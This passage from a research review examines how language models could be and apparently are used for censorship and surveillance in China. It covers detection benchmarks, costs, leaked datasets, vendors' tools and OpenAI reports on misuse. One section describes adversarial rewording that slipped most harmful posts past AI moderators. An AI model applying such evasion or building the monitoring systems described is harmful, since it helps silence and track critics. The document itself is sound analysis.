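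### Suppression that nobody hears about

Researchers study protests that topple a government or reach dozens of cities, but usually not those that censors stop on the first afternoon. If 100 local grievances begin to draw crowds and censorship stops 90 of them before anyone elsewhere finds out, people who study the ten that became famous will find that censorship failed every time. The protests of November 2022 and those in Nepal are famous because censorship didn't stop them, so they can help explain how censorship fails but not how often.

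Natural experiments have a similar bias, because they need an abrupt change that researchers can date. Instagram was blocked overnight, and millions of people looked for a way to regain access. Quieter methods, such as the gradual throttling of Google, are harder to study because researchers have no single day to compare with the one before.

Qin and colleagues partly avoid this problem by including every city on every day, whether or not anything happened. But a protest appears in their data only if someone outside the mainland heard about it. If censors became better at hiding protests after 2013, some of the apparent decline in contagion could be a decline in reporting.

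The leaked Weibo orders would be a better place to start, because each one records a subject that managers wanted to suppress before anyone knew whether it would lead to a protest. Researchers could follow the subject of every order, including those that never led to a protest, and compare how often protests occurred with the rate for similar subjects that Weibo left alone.

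## Tests of language models at spotting forbidden speech

Better software might have caught more of the flipped and refilmed protest videos of November 2022, depending on its accuracy. Researchers have tested language models on insults, pornography, gambling adverts and other material that platforms remove, but seldom on political posts.

### Setting up the model

To use a language model as a reviewer, a platform sends it written rules, the post and any relevant context, such as the news story above a comment. The model returns a label or a score. The platform can then publish posts with low scores, block those with high scores and ask a person to check the rest.

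The rules can be long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in the moderation policy of Bluesky, a microblogging platform, and 26,000 in Meta's (*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*).

Context can matter as much as the rules. Suppose one person writes "See you all on the walk tonight" under a photo of a puppy, and another writes the same words under a news story about a polluting factory. A keyword filter would treat both comments alike, and so would a language model given only the sentence. Given the photo or the story as well, the model might score the first comment 2 out of 100 and the second 90. It might give the same words 50 under a story about a new footpath past the county office, and a reviewer would have to decide.

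A platform can also give the model past decisions to imitate. This could suit censors, who could pass on recently deleted posts without writing down the rule. Majumdar's team found that examples worked about as well as written rules. But the examples made commercial models about three times as expensive to run, and slowed down open models (which anyone can download) more than sixfold. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a cheaper method, in which software finds similar past cases and counts each one's label as a vote. Moderators change the policy by relabelling the cases.

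### Ordinary posts

Majumdar's team tested models on 4,000 Bluesky posts, many with images. Two researchers labelled each post according to Bluesky's rules, and a third settled disagreements. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, only 27 broke the rules. Google's Gemini 3.5 did best, catching 67 percent of those posts, and 55 percent of its flags were correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 caught 58 percent, and 31 percent of its flags were correct. Bluesky's own system flagged no posts wrongly but caught only 12 percent. With only 27 forbidden posts in the sample, each one changes the share caught by almost 4 percentage points.

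The models looked far better on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled as breaking its rules, where Gemini 3.5 had a recall of 97 percent and a precision of 88 percent. Most of these posts did break the rules, which makes high precision easy to achieve. Bluesky had also already found them, so they were probably more obvious than the ones it missed. A benchmark built from a platform's past removals can therefore make a model look much more accurate than it would be on everyday posts.

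The models flagged too much when given only a short definition of each forbidden category, and adding detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags. Llama Guard, a model specialised in AI safety, had an F1 score of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it is based on. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. Giving Llama Guard the full policy did not close the gap, so a ready-made safety filter may be a poor starting point for a censor with different rules.

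Political memes are harder to assess. According to Majumdar and colleagues, earlier benchmarks that combined pictures with text covered only hate speech. A political joke may pair a harmless caption with a harmless picture, and recognizing why anyone would object requires knowledge of the news.

### Coded language

Coded language is rare in everyday writing. For *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), Wan, Li and Huang read 5,391 Chinese-language reviews of American restaurants and found coded wording in 19. They then searched a much larger collection and assembled 7,744 reviews, 900 of them coded. DeepSeek-V3.2 found 79 percent of the coded reviews, and 23 percent of its flags were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 92 percent, but a third of its flags were wrong.

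Disguised insults were harder for slightly older models. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 500 Xiaohongshu posts that replaced words with similar-sounding ones. Half were insults and half were harmless jokes or typing errors. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best F1 score but caught only 54 percent of the insults. GPT-4o missed 141 of the 250 insults. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step, it missed 157, including one that it interpreted as an ordinary remark about a building.

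*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 5,002 Chinese posts that had escaped platforms' filters until users reported them. The posts contained insults, pornography, spam, gambling or fraud, and attempts to lure people to other sites. The models missed 38 percent on average, ranging from 32 percent for GPT-5.5 to 43 percent for GLM 5.1. When the researchers used software to reword the posts after each rejection, the average share that got through and remained readable rose to 80 percent.

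Existing filters had missed every post in this test, and the language model caught 62 percent of them. If a platform's old filter catches 800 of 1,000 forbidden posts and a language model catches 62 percent of the rest, the total rises to about 920. The true gain may be smaller, because the test leaves out posts that nobody understood well enough to report. Jian's team also included no harmless posts, so the test can't measure false positives.

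| Test | Model | Forbidden or coded share of test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues, random posts | Gemini 3.5 | 2.7% | 55% | 67% |
| Majumdar and colleagues, posts already labelled by Bluesky | Gemini 3.5 | 84% | 88% | 97% |
| Wan and colleagues, coded reviews | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 77% | 79% |
| Guo and colleagues, disguised insults | o3-mini | 50% | 88% | 54% |
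| Jian and colleagues, posts that had escaped filters | GPT-5.5 | 100% | not measured | 68% |

### New wording and new instructions

A known word in a new disguise is easier to detect than an ordinary word that has taken on a new meaning. *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that looks for disguised words using a list of toxic words and a map of Chinese characters that sound alike. The software finds possible matches, and a language model uses the rest of the sentence to judge which are real. This can catch a disguise that nobody has used before, as long as the hidden word is on the list.

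*From Utterances to Networks* (2026) studies the second problem in slang on the discussion site Reddit. The researchers first ran a text search for comments containing terms from a glossary, which saved computing time. They then gave models the glossary and asked which terms each comment used in their slang sense. Censors could do the same with euphemisms, but this method would miss any that no one had added to the glossary.

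Better instructions can fix some failures. In *ChineseHarm-Bench*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested models on 5,000 rule-breaking messages from a large Chinese platform and 1,000 harmless texts. Adding expert rules to the instructions raised GPT-4o's average F1 score from 0.71 to 0.78, and its score on illegal adverts from 0.53 to 0.75. But the added rules lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on fraud from 0.63 to 0.51.

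These gains are probably close to the best case, because the annotators wrote the rules while reading the same pool of messages that supplied the test, and so had already seen the tricks. Guo's team tried a more general fix, giving the model each post's pronunciation in the Latin alphabet as well as its characters. GPT-4o then caught 16 more insults and wrongly flagged three more harmless posts, but it still missed half of the insults.

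A language model can apply an edited instruction to the next post, but someone has to notice the new wording first. If reviewers take three hours to spot a euphemism and ten minutes to describe it in the instruction, the euphemism circulates for more than three hours. None of these studies measured how long this process takes on a working platform.

Retraining a model may not help much with new wording. Jian and colleagues retrained three small models on 5,000 real posts that experts had labelled, and the models were about as easy to get past as before.

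*Case as Judge* warns that small changes in a policy's wording can alter decisions about the same posts. But Majumdar found that 95 to 96 percent of decisions stayed the same when the model received more or less of the policy. On a platform with 100 million posts a day, though, a change in even 1 percent of decisions affects a million posts.

*GMP* (2026) tested more than 20 models on English text and found that they struggled to follow new rules that contradicted their earlier training. In 2013, Chinese platforms deleted loyal posts about a protest. A censor who wants a model to do the same might run into this problem, because the model may have learned that praising the police is harmless, but the benchmark did not test that case.

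### Minority languages

There is much less evidence for languages with little digital text. *UNITYAI-GUARD* (2025) presents classifiers for toxic text in seven Indian languages. It reports that toxic text is harder to detect when people mix languages, use different scripts or write in dialect. It also reports that Perspective API, a popular tool for scoring toxic comments, supports Hindi and a mixture of Hindi and English but no other Indian language. *Mod-Guide* (2026) reports that few researchers have tested whether giving language models reference documents helps them moderate posts about minority identity, especially outside English.

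*TLUE* (2025) includes a multiple-choice safety test in Tibetan. A model could pass it and still miss most forbidden Tibetan posts, because choosing the right answer from a list is very different from finding one such post among thousands of harmless ones.

Poor software doesn't necessarily protect people who write in Tibetan or Uyghur. There are far fewer posts in these languages than in Chinese, so a platform can hire people to read them. It can also refuse to publish posts in a language it can't check.

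### A hundred million posts a day

Even a small error rate produces many mistakes on a big platform. If a platform gets 100 million posts a day and one in 1,000 is forbidden, a model that catches 95 percent of the forbidden posts finds 95,000 and misses 5,000. The number of wrong flags depends on the model's false-positive rate, the share of allowed posts that it flags. The last column assumes that a person checks every flag and that each reviewer can handle 1,000 a day.

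| False-positive rate | Wrong flags | All flags | Precision | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999,000 | 1,094,000 | 9% | 1,094 |
| 0.1% | 99,900 | 194,900 | 49% | 195 |
| 0.01% | 9,990 | 104,990 | 90% | 105 |

Gemini 3.5's results on the random Bluesky posts imply a false-positive rate of about 1.5 percent. With that rate and its recall of 67 percent, it would produce about 1.6 million flags a day on the imaginary platform. Only 4 percent of the flags would be correct, and the company would need 1,600 reviewers.

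A platform could tolerate a precision of 4 percent. Xiaohongshu reportedly already employs more than 4,500 censors, who could check flagged posts. Even if the company deleted every flagged post without checking, someone who wrote one harmless post a day would lose one about every two months. That would annoy users, but many would stay.

Published tests are usually too small to show which row of the table a model belongs in. Majumdar's team also tested 1,000 posts from verified organisations, and no model flagged any of them. The actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, which would mean a precision of 24 percent on the imaginary platform. Researchers would need tens of thousands of harmless posts to distinguish a rate of 0.1 percent from 0.01 percent.

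How often a model wrongly flags harmless text also depends on the kind of text. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), a report from Alibaba's security laboratory, describes a moderation model that wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of harmless requests written for chatbots, compared with 2.91 percent for the general model it was trained from. With 95 percent recall, those rates would give a precision of 35 percent and 3 percent on the imaginary platform. But most chatbot requests are easy cases. The model would probably make more mistakes on angry but permitted complaints about a factory, which are much more like forbidden posts.

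### The cost of reading everything

A 2023 estimate put the cost of having GPT-4 read a day's *New York Times* (120,000 words) at $7.20. A person reading 300 words a minute would need between six and seven hours.

The bills from the Bluesky test give a rough price for 2026. Running GPT-5.6 over the 4,000 posts cost $17 with the shortest instructions and $63 with the full policy. The full policy added 2,772 words to each request, or 11 million words across all the posts, so GPT-5.6 cost about $4 per million extra words. Gemini 3.5's bill rose from $26 to $49, or about $2 per million extra words. At those prices, the 120,000 words would cost between 25 and 50 cents, roughly a thirtieth to a fifteenth of the 2023 price. AI companies often discount text that repeats from one request to the next, as the policy did here, so new text might cost somewhat more.

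Using a model to read a newspaper is much cheaper than using one to moderate a platform, where it has to read the rules again with every post. With the full policy, each Bluesky post cost 1.2 to 1.6 cents. At that rate, 100 million posts a day would cost $1.2 million to $1.6 million a day, or about $450 million to $575 million a year. The shortest instructions would cut the daily cost to between $425,000 and $650,000, but the model would flag many more harmless posts.

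Human review costs more, but the difference is smaller than the newspaper example suggests. Jian and colleagues paid professional Chinese moderators about 240 yuan ($34) a day. If each moderator checked 1,000 posts a day, checking a post would cost 3.4 cents, two to three times as much as using the commercial models. But the platform would need 100,000 moderators. A model can also check a post before anyone sees it.

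A large company can save much more by running an open model on its own computers. In the Bluesky test, Google's open model Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy and was almost as accurate as Gemini 3.5. At that speed, processing 100 million posts a day would require about 1,400 copies running around the clock. Assuming each copy costs $50 a day to run, the total would be about $70,000 a day. Posts without images should be quicker and cheaper to process.

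The company could also use a small classifier to choose which posts the language model reads. If the classifier passed on 5 percent of posts, even the commercial models would cost only about $60,000 to $80,000 a day. But the language model would never receive the forbidden posts that the classifier missed. If each caught 95 percent of the forbidden posts it received, together they would catch only about 90 percent. The classifier would be especially likely to miss posts that use new euphemisms, which the language model is supposed to help catch.

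### From toxic posts to political ones

Most public tests cover hate speech, insults, pornography or scams. Even Liu, Cheng and colleagues, who obtained records from a major Chinese platform, did not include a political category. Political rules are secret and can change overnight, whereas a rule against gambling adverts stays much the same from week to week. Weibo, for example, suddenly began deleting posts that gave the death toll of the 2012 Beijing floods. A test that gives each post one permanent label can't measure how well a model adapts to such a change.

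*A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship* (Ze, Hu and Prodani, 2025) reports one of the few public tests on real political deletions. The researchers trained classifiers on 274,356 Weibo posts from 2012, of which the platform had censored 9,755. Their simplest method, which looked only at the word in each post most closely associated with censorship, got an F1 score of 0.57, averaged across censored and uncensored posts. BERT, a small language model from 2018 that they retrained for the task, got 0.73. Almost any method does well on uncensored posts because there are so many of them, so BERT's F1 score for censored posts must have been only about 0.5.

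Ze and colleagues also tried a method that used all the words in a post but not their order. It got 0.74, slightly more than BERT. But BERT was better at ranking posts by risk. Given one censored and one uncensored post, BERT scored the censored one higher 94 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the word-based method. A censor with limited staff could use such a ranking to decide what to read first.

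The researchers divided the posts at random, so the classifiers could be trained and tested on different posts about the same event. The classifiers would probably do worse on an event that was not in their training data. A fairer test would give a model only the instructions that censors had at the time. The leaked Weibo orders from 2012 make this partly possible, but a modern language model would still have an unfair advantage, because its training data probably covers the major events of 2012 and which of them the government censored.

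Alibaba has tested current models on its in-house "Political Risk" test. The specialised Yuvion model scored 95 out of 100, Alibaba's general model Qwen3-Max scored 89, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 88. General models may therefore need little extra training to recognise the political content that worries a Chinese company. However, outsiders can't repeat the test, and a high score on a fixed set of posts doesn't measure how well a model performs when the rules change.

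A benchmark's correct answers may also differ from a censor's. Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao (2026), in *Beyond English and Evasion*, wrote 397 satirical prompts in Chinese about public affairs to test how chatbots respond. They consider the satire harmless and say that a chatbot should neither refuse it nor treat it as fact. A censor might want to delete all of it. A model could score well because it recognises satire or because it doesn't detect anything wrong with the text, and only the ability to recognise satire would be useful to a censor.

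Public tests become less informative as they age. Zaghouani and colleagues point out that models train on text from the web, which may include the test itself. Scores also depend on how researchers run a test. On the ChineseHarm-Bench data, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.73 without the expert rules and 0.80 with them when the benchmark's creators tested it, but only 0.54 when Alibaba did. Alibaba's Yuvion scored 0.98, so its lead over DeepSeek-R1 is much larger using Alibaba's score for DeepSeek-R1 than using either of the creators' scores.

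Accuracy can also fall sharply when the text comes from a new source. For *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt trained a classifier on articles from the Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike and from Chinese Wikipedia to distinguish text published under Chinese censorship from text published without it. It was right 99.98 percent of the time on articles from those two sources that it had not seen. On articles from Chinese state media and the *New York Times*, its accuracy fell to 91 percent, so its error rate rose from about one in 5,000 to one in 11. A filter trained on posts about recent scandals could have similar trouble with a new scandal, though this classifier doesn't look for forbidden posts.

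## Leaks and reports on language models in use by censors

A language model can do well on a test without any censor using it. Evidence that censors use these models comes mainly from leaked files, companies' descriptions of their own products, job adverts and user accounts that AI companies have closed. Much of this evidence describes plans, so this section sorts systems into four grades. "Proposed" means someone has described or asked for a system, "built" means the software exists, "in use" means officials or companies run it on real material, and "shown to work" means someone has measured what it achieves.

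### The dataset on an unsecured server

The best-known leak became public in March 2025. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, had found hundreds of gigabytes of data on an unsecured server linked to the Chinese search company Baidu. The technology news site TechCrunch reported that the dataset held about 133,000 items, the latest from December 2024.

China Media Project (2025), a group that studies Chinese media, examined a small part of the data. Each item contained an article and an instruction telling a language model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and put the article in one of 38 categories. Some categories, such as culture and sports, were harmless. The three with the highest priority were military information, social developments and current affairs. Social developments included "social problems, livelihood contradictions,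 emergencies", so an article about Lin's walk to the county office would have belonged there. When given the instruction and an article, Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot returned a category in a format that other software can read.

The model's task was to sort articles, not to decide which to delete. The stated goal was to supply "public opinion monitoring", an industry that emerged from 2008 to tell officials and companies what people were saying online. By 2013, local governments made up 57 percent of its clients. The leaked articles included advice for families whose relatives Shanghai police had detained without charge, and a friendly bulletin about Indian and Chinese soldiers on their Himalayan border. A censor might delete the advice but would have no reason to delete the bulletin. Higher officials could use the same categories to learn what was going wrong in the provinces.

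Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) mentions analysts who went further and saw the leak as a sign that software was replacing thousands of human censors. They may be right, since a censor with too much to read would want the articles sorted first. But nobody has established who built the dataset or what happened to the labels. China Media Project could not confirm that the data came from Baidu, although it assumes so in parts of its article. Baidu sells cloud services, so the data may have belonged to a customer.

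The dataset is also too small to reveal much about the scale of any system. At the prices in the Bluesky test, a commercial model could label 133,000 short posts for about $2,000. Articles are longer, but a small contractor could have afforded even ten times that price. But the count may cover only part of the server's contents, because hundreds of gigabytes divided among 133,000 items is more than a megabyte each, far more than the text of an article takes up.

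The word "annotator" suggests another possible use. A company could have a language model label enough articles to train a small classifier, which would cost much less to run. This would ease the shortage of labelled examples that Yang and Roberts described, but only for subjects people had dared to publish about.

### Censorship as a product

Small Chinese platforms have to remove forbidden posts just as large ones do, but they can seldom afford to develop their own software. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) report in *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), that this duty has created a market for moderation tools. They say that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, which built moderation systems for their own apps, now sell such tools to other companies.

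Baidu's product covers text, pictures, audio, video and live streams. Its models, which belong to the same Ernie family as the chatbot, estimate how likely an item is to break a rule. Depending on the score, the customer's platform can block the item, limit its spread or send it to a human reviewer. Reviewers work from separate queues for high-risk and ordinary items. The software records each decision and the rule behind it. Other reviewers recheck a sample, and the results are used to train the models further. Customers who must keep their data in-house can install everything on their own servers.

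Tencent sells a similar platform called Tianyu, which it also uses on WeChat and QQ. Another Tencent system gives users risk scores and penalises repeat offenders more heavily. The system can also check nicknames, group chats and announcements in workplace software. The details about ByteDance mostly concern its own video app, Douyin, where software and human reviewers screen videos before the app recommends them widely.

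Smaller companies also sell to officials. Eefung, a firm in Changsha, offers software that monitors social networks for trouble and helps analysts write reports about it. Eefung claims that the report-writing tool makes analysts more than ten times as efficient. An overstretched district office like the one Zhang, Xu and Liu studied might buy the tool even if it only doubled the staff's output.

These products are in use, but most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies selling them. Baidu advertises that its platform finds pornography, abusive advertising and disgusting images as well as "prohibited content", so some customers may mainly want a pornography filter. The companies' descriptions don't give the share of forbidden political posts the tools catch or the share of harmless posts they block.

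Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI "now performs much of the work" of online censorship in China. That is plausible, but they use "AI" for a wide range of software, including older classifiers, and the first item on their list of censorship methods is the keyword filter. Their evidence doesn't separate what language models have added from what companies could already do in 2020. The only censorship experiment they ran tests how chatbots respond to sensitive pictures, not how platforms handle users' posts.

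ASPI describes itself as independent and exists to give the Australian government ideas on defence and security. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the study, which recommends policies for resisting China's use of AI. This background doesn't make the product descriptions wrong, and readers of Chinese can check many of them. But it is a reason for caution where the authors infer what the Chinese state can do from what a company advertises. For example, they rely largely on Baidu's own account when they write that its platform "industrialises pre-emptive, configurable, multimodal censorship".

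### Companies that still hire reviewers

The same study offers evidence against full automation. Ryan's team collected about 100 job adverts from 2025 for content reviewers. Employers wanted "political acumen" and a "strong sense of news sensitivity", but most asked for little more than a bachelor's degree and basic computer skills. The most common pay was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month ($420 to $840). Managers, who also had to understand databases and work with engineers, typically earned 10,000 to 20,000 yuan.

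Many adverts also expected reviewers to improve the software by reporting its false positives, false negatives and any new slang. The tests of language models suggest this is because somebody has to notice a new euphemism before the software can detect it.

The job adverts can't show whether companies need fewer reviewers than before, because they only record hiring. Suppose a platform had 1,000 reviewers in 2022 and still has 1,000 today, although people now post twice as much. Software has taken over much of the work, but the company still advertises whenever a reviewer leaves. To measure the change, researchers would need yearly staff numbers and the number of posts that reviewers read.

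There is also no current total to compare with the 2013 estimate of 50,000 to 75,000 censors. The Open Technology Fund, which Ryan's team cites, found more than 3,000 recruitment firms supplying censorship staff in 2025, but that count doesn't show how many people each firm supplies.

Low pay for human censors gives companies less reason to automate. A censor who earns 3,000 yuan for 22 days' work and checks 1,000 posts a day costs about 1.9 US cents per post, not much more than the commercial models in the Bluesky test. Open models that a company runs itself are far cheaper, so people can't compete with them on price for reading every post. But people are still cheap enough to review doubtful cases, especially if one bad mistake could bring a large fine.

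Savings for the state are even harder to find. Law writes that it is unclear whether AI has made "stability maintenance", China's term for keeping public order, cheaper. A Taiwanese institute estimated its cost in 2019 at 1.33 trillion yuan, more than the official military budget. Even using commercial models to read 100 million posts a day, at the highest price from the Bluesky test, would cost about 0.3 percent of that, so a government could save a great deal on reading posts without visibly changing the total.

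### What users asked ChatGPT to design

OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, but people there reach it through VPNs, and some of them appear to work for the state. The company has closed accounts that broke its rules and published some of what their users typed.

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes ChatGPT users who wrote sales pitches for a tool called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to the pitches, the tool would read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other foreign platforms, look for calls to join demonstrations about human rights in China, and pass what it found to the Chinese authorities. The users claimed that their findings had already gone to embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in Germany, Britain and the United States. One user also asked ChatGPT to fix code that seemed to belong to the tool. The model mentioned most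 often in the code was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that can run on the user's own machine, where OpenAI can't observe it. Meta replied that if the users had its model, it was probably one of many available to them, including Chinese ones (The Star's *OpenAI bans accounts appearing to work on a surveillance tool* (2025)).

Later requests were less advanced. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes one user who asked for project plans for a "probe" that would scan six foreign platforms for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. Another user, probably connected to a government body, asked for a proposal for software that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by Uyghurs whom the police considered high-risk. Neither asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had built either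 system.

A request described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) was closer to ordinary censorship. The user wanted a concept for a system to collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos, analyse the content and send out risk warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but did not explain how to collect it. Users in the same group had also asked for assessments of the risks from protests, petitioners and bullying in schools. The focus on key persons is consistent with the leaked Weibo orders, in which a user's influence best predicted whether there was an instruction to report them.

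These cases are good evidence that people close to the Chinese state want language models to read social media for them, but they reveal little about the systems those people already have. An official with a working system doesn't need ChatGPT to write a proposal for one, so the requests probably come disproportionately from people at an early stage or from contractors looking for customers.

OpenAI can see only how its own service is used. Chinese platforms can run Chinese models themselves and have strong reasons not to send secret lists of forbidden subjects to an American company, so the routine use of a model on Weibo would never appear in OpenAI's records. OpenAI also publishes only some of the cases it finds, and warns that the October 2025 cases look like individuals experimenting rather than institutions adopting its models. The company also has an interest in the subject. Its reports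 promote "democratic AI" as an alternative to China's, and part of the June 2026 report concerns a campaign against OpenAI.

### Three hundred operators in one province

In the most detailed case, someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign.

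OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) summarises this user's reports, which described "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad, with 300 operators in the user's province and similar teams in others. The teams worked on Weibo, WeChat and more than 300 foreign platforms, using thousands of accounts, many of them fake. They used AI to monitor and profile people, translate, and write posts. One monthly report mentioned trials of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and of YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images.

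Investigators at OpenAI matched some of these claims to material online. They found the campaign's hashtag against Takaichi and fake obituaries of the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive. They could not check the number of operators. That number comes from reports meant for the user's superiors, and an office that wants a bigger budget has reason to exaggerate. OpenAI's *Operation "Sneer Review"* (2025) describes accounts that mass-produced political comments and also used ChatGPT to draft their performance reviews.

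If the number is roughly right, writing can't be the main reason an operation with language models needed 300 people in one province. The user recorded that their unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms. Over a year, that would be about 167 posts per person, fewer than one per working day, and one language model could write them all in a day. The staff presumably spent their time on other work, such as creating accounts, replacing those that platforms closed, and dealing with targets in person. The reports describe police interrogating a young woman over a pro-Taiwan tweet, and officers putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives.

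More text would not have helped much, because hardly anyone read what the teams produced. Fewer than 150 of the 50,000 posts got more than 300 shares or comments. No video that investigators found from the Takaichi campaign had more than four views, and the user said that platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. A Russian case in the same report suggests that the number of followers mattered more. Someone connected with the Russian media network Rybar had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and six of them appeared on different accounts. An account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views for its tweet, while one with 827 followers got 57.

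The Chinese teams may have had more success at getting other people's posts removed. The Chinese government can't delete a post on X, so the operators tried to trick X into doing it. They reportedly posted abuse under tweets by the dissident Hui Bo, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. They also created dozens of copies of his account to mislead people searching for him. In late November 2025, X was restricting Hui's account, and a search for him brought up the fakes. The complaints may not have caused the restriction, but the method takes little effort, and a language model could reduce that effort further by writing thousands of complaints that all look different.

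The staffing figures provide little evidence of how far China has automated the reading of domestic posts, because these teams were mostly trying to influence or intimidate people on platforms that the government doesn't control. Most of that work would be unnecessary on Weibo, where the company can delete whatever it likes.

### Monitoring Tibetan, Uyghur and Mongolian

Minority languages are a clearer case of censors lacking software that can read what people write. Ryan and colleagues say that DeepSeek and other large commercial models handle these languages badly because companies have little to gain from serving them. China has about 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans and 6 million Mongolians, and not all of them read their own language.

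The state is paying for the work instead. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops language models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. Its website describes the goal as a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would collect posts, including pictures and videos, follow topics, judge the mood and issue warnings. The laboratory also aims to monitor countries along the Belt and Road, China's foreign infrastructure programme, where millions of people speak some of the same languages. In September 2025 the Tibetan branch of the carrier China Mobile advertised for help in moving a Tibetan language model to Huawei servers. So at least one such model exists, though it could be for translation or customer service.

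The Ethnic Unity Law, in force since the summer of 2026, obliges platforms to delete and report material that undermines ethnic unity, and directs local governments to improve their early warning of ethnic tension. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, a prize-winning student essay published by the newsletter ChinaTalk, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue that the software cannot yet meet these demands. The models Lopez tested still wrote hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian when he asked. He found signs that the state was making progress with minority-language data, but no signs that this progress was reaching commercial models.

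That test measures whether a model refuses to write something, which is only loosely related to whether it would recognise the same text in a post. A model might write an insult in Kazakh because nobody trained it to refuse in that language, yet label the insult correctly if a platform asked it to. A platform could also translate posts into Chinese before checking them, which would catch plain statements better than puns. A specialised model in a state laboratory may also be much better than those available to a student.

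Lopez and Ottinger also suggest that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce so broad a law. That seems doubtful for posts in the smaller languages. If a tenth of China's Tibetans each wrote one post a day in Tibetan, there would be 600,000 posts, which 600 people could check by reading 1,000 each a day. Paying them 4,500 yuan a month each would cost about $4.6 million a year. Finding 600 politically reliable people who read Tibetan might be harder than paying them, but companies are already recruiting, and Ryan's team reproduces an advert for a reviewer who knows Tibetan and Uyghur. Better software would matter more for private messages and for videos, which take longer to check.

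### Evidence from exported systems

The systems that China exports also include human staff. Law cites an analysis of leaked files on this technology by the research group InterSecLab. Software looks for unusual patterns in network traffic and scores users' behaviour, while analysts review the alerts, decide how to respond and adjust the system's sensitivity. This is machine learning applied to connections, so it isn't evidence that any foreign government uses a language model to read its citizens' posts.

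The Rybar case isn't either. It concerns Russian propaganda for foreign readers, and its most ambitious plans were for election interference in Africa.

### From use to effect

| System | Grade | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked dataset with 38 categories | Built | Who made it and whether anyone used the labels |
| Tencent's and Baidu's moderation tools | In use | Accuracy on political posts, and how much language models contribute |
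| Qianyue monitoring tool | Proposed, with some code | Whether it ever ran |
| "Probe", Uyghur travel warnings and "key persons" system | Proposed | Whether anyone built them |
| Local language models in "cyber special operations" | In use, at least on trial, by one user's account | Whether the account is true, and what the models achieved |
| Minority-language monitoring platform | Proposed, with some language models built | Whether it reads real posts |

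Nothing in the table has reached the fourth grade. The closest thing to a measured effect comes from a study of facial recognition cameras. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared Chinese local governments' purchases of facial recognition with records of local unrest. Governments bought more after unrest, which makes the technology's effect hard to measure, because the places with the most cameras will tend to be those with the most protests.

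The researchers dealt with this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but isn't affected by police purchases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good weather raises the chance of a protest from 2 percent to 3 percent in cities with little facial recognition, but only from 2 to 2.3 percent in cities that had already bought a lot. The difference would suggest that the technology keeps some people at home. Beraja and colleagues found this kind of pattern. They also found that companies with government contracts went on to develop more software, including products for commercial customers, much as Tencent and Baidu have turned the censorship required of them into something they can sell.

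The result doesn't apply directly to language models. A camera helps the police find people who have already gone to a protest, so it works mainly through fear. A model that hides Lin's comment works through friction, even if her neighbours never know the model exists. Facial recognition also has a fixed right answer, because a face either belongs to a particular person or doesn't, while the rules for posts keep changing.

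The research design is hard to copy too. Cities buy cameras at different times, so researchers can compare cities, but Weibo can change its filter for the whole country at once, which leaves no city for comparison. Researchers might instead be able to compare small platforms, which buy Tencent's or Baidu's software at different times. If they knew the dates, they could submit the same kinds of post to platforms with and without the software.

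## Audits of chatbots that withhold political answers

Outsiders can rarely test the software that checks posts on WeChat or Weibo, but anyone can question a chatbot and record its answers. Researchers have therefore measured the censorship of chatbots' answers in far more detail than the use of language models to censor people.

This kind of censorship matters because some people now ask a chatbot instead of searching. Suppose one of Lin's neighbours looks up the chemical plant. A search engine gives her links to several publishers, and if the state has blocked one of them, she sees a page that won't load. A chatbot gives her a single account, and the company that runs the chatbot decides what to include. If the account leaves out the protest, nothing on her screen shows that anything is missing.

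### How companies control answers

Censorship can affect an answer in three ways. Views that censors have removed from the web appear less often in a model's training text. The developer then trains the model further on examples of good and bad answers, which can teach it to refuse certain questions or give the official account. Separate filters can also block the user's question or the model's answer.

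Filters run on the company's own servers, so they affect only people who use its service. People who download an open model, and companies that build products on it, avoid the filters but still get whatever behavior was trained into the model.

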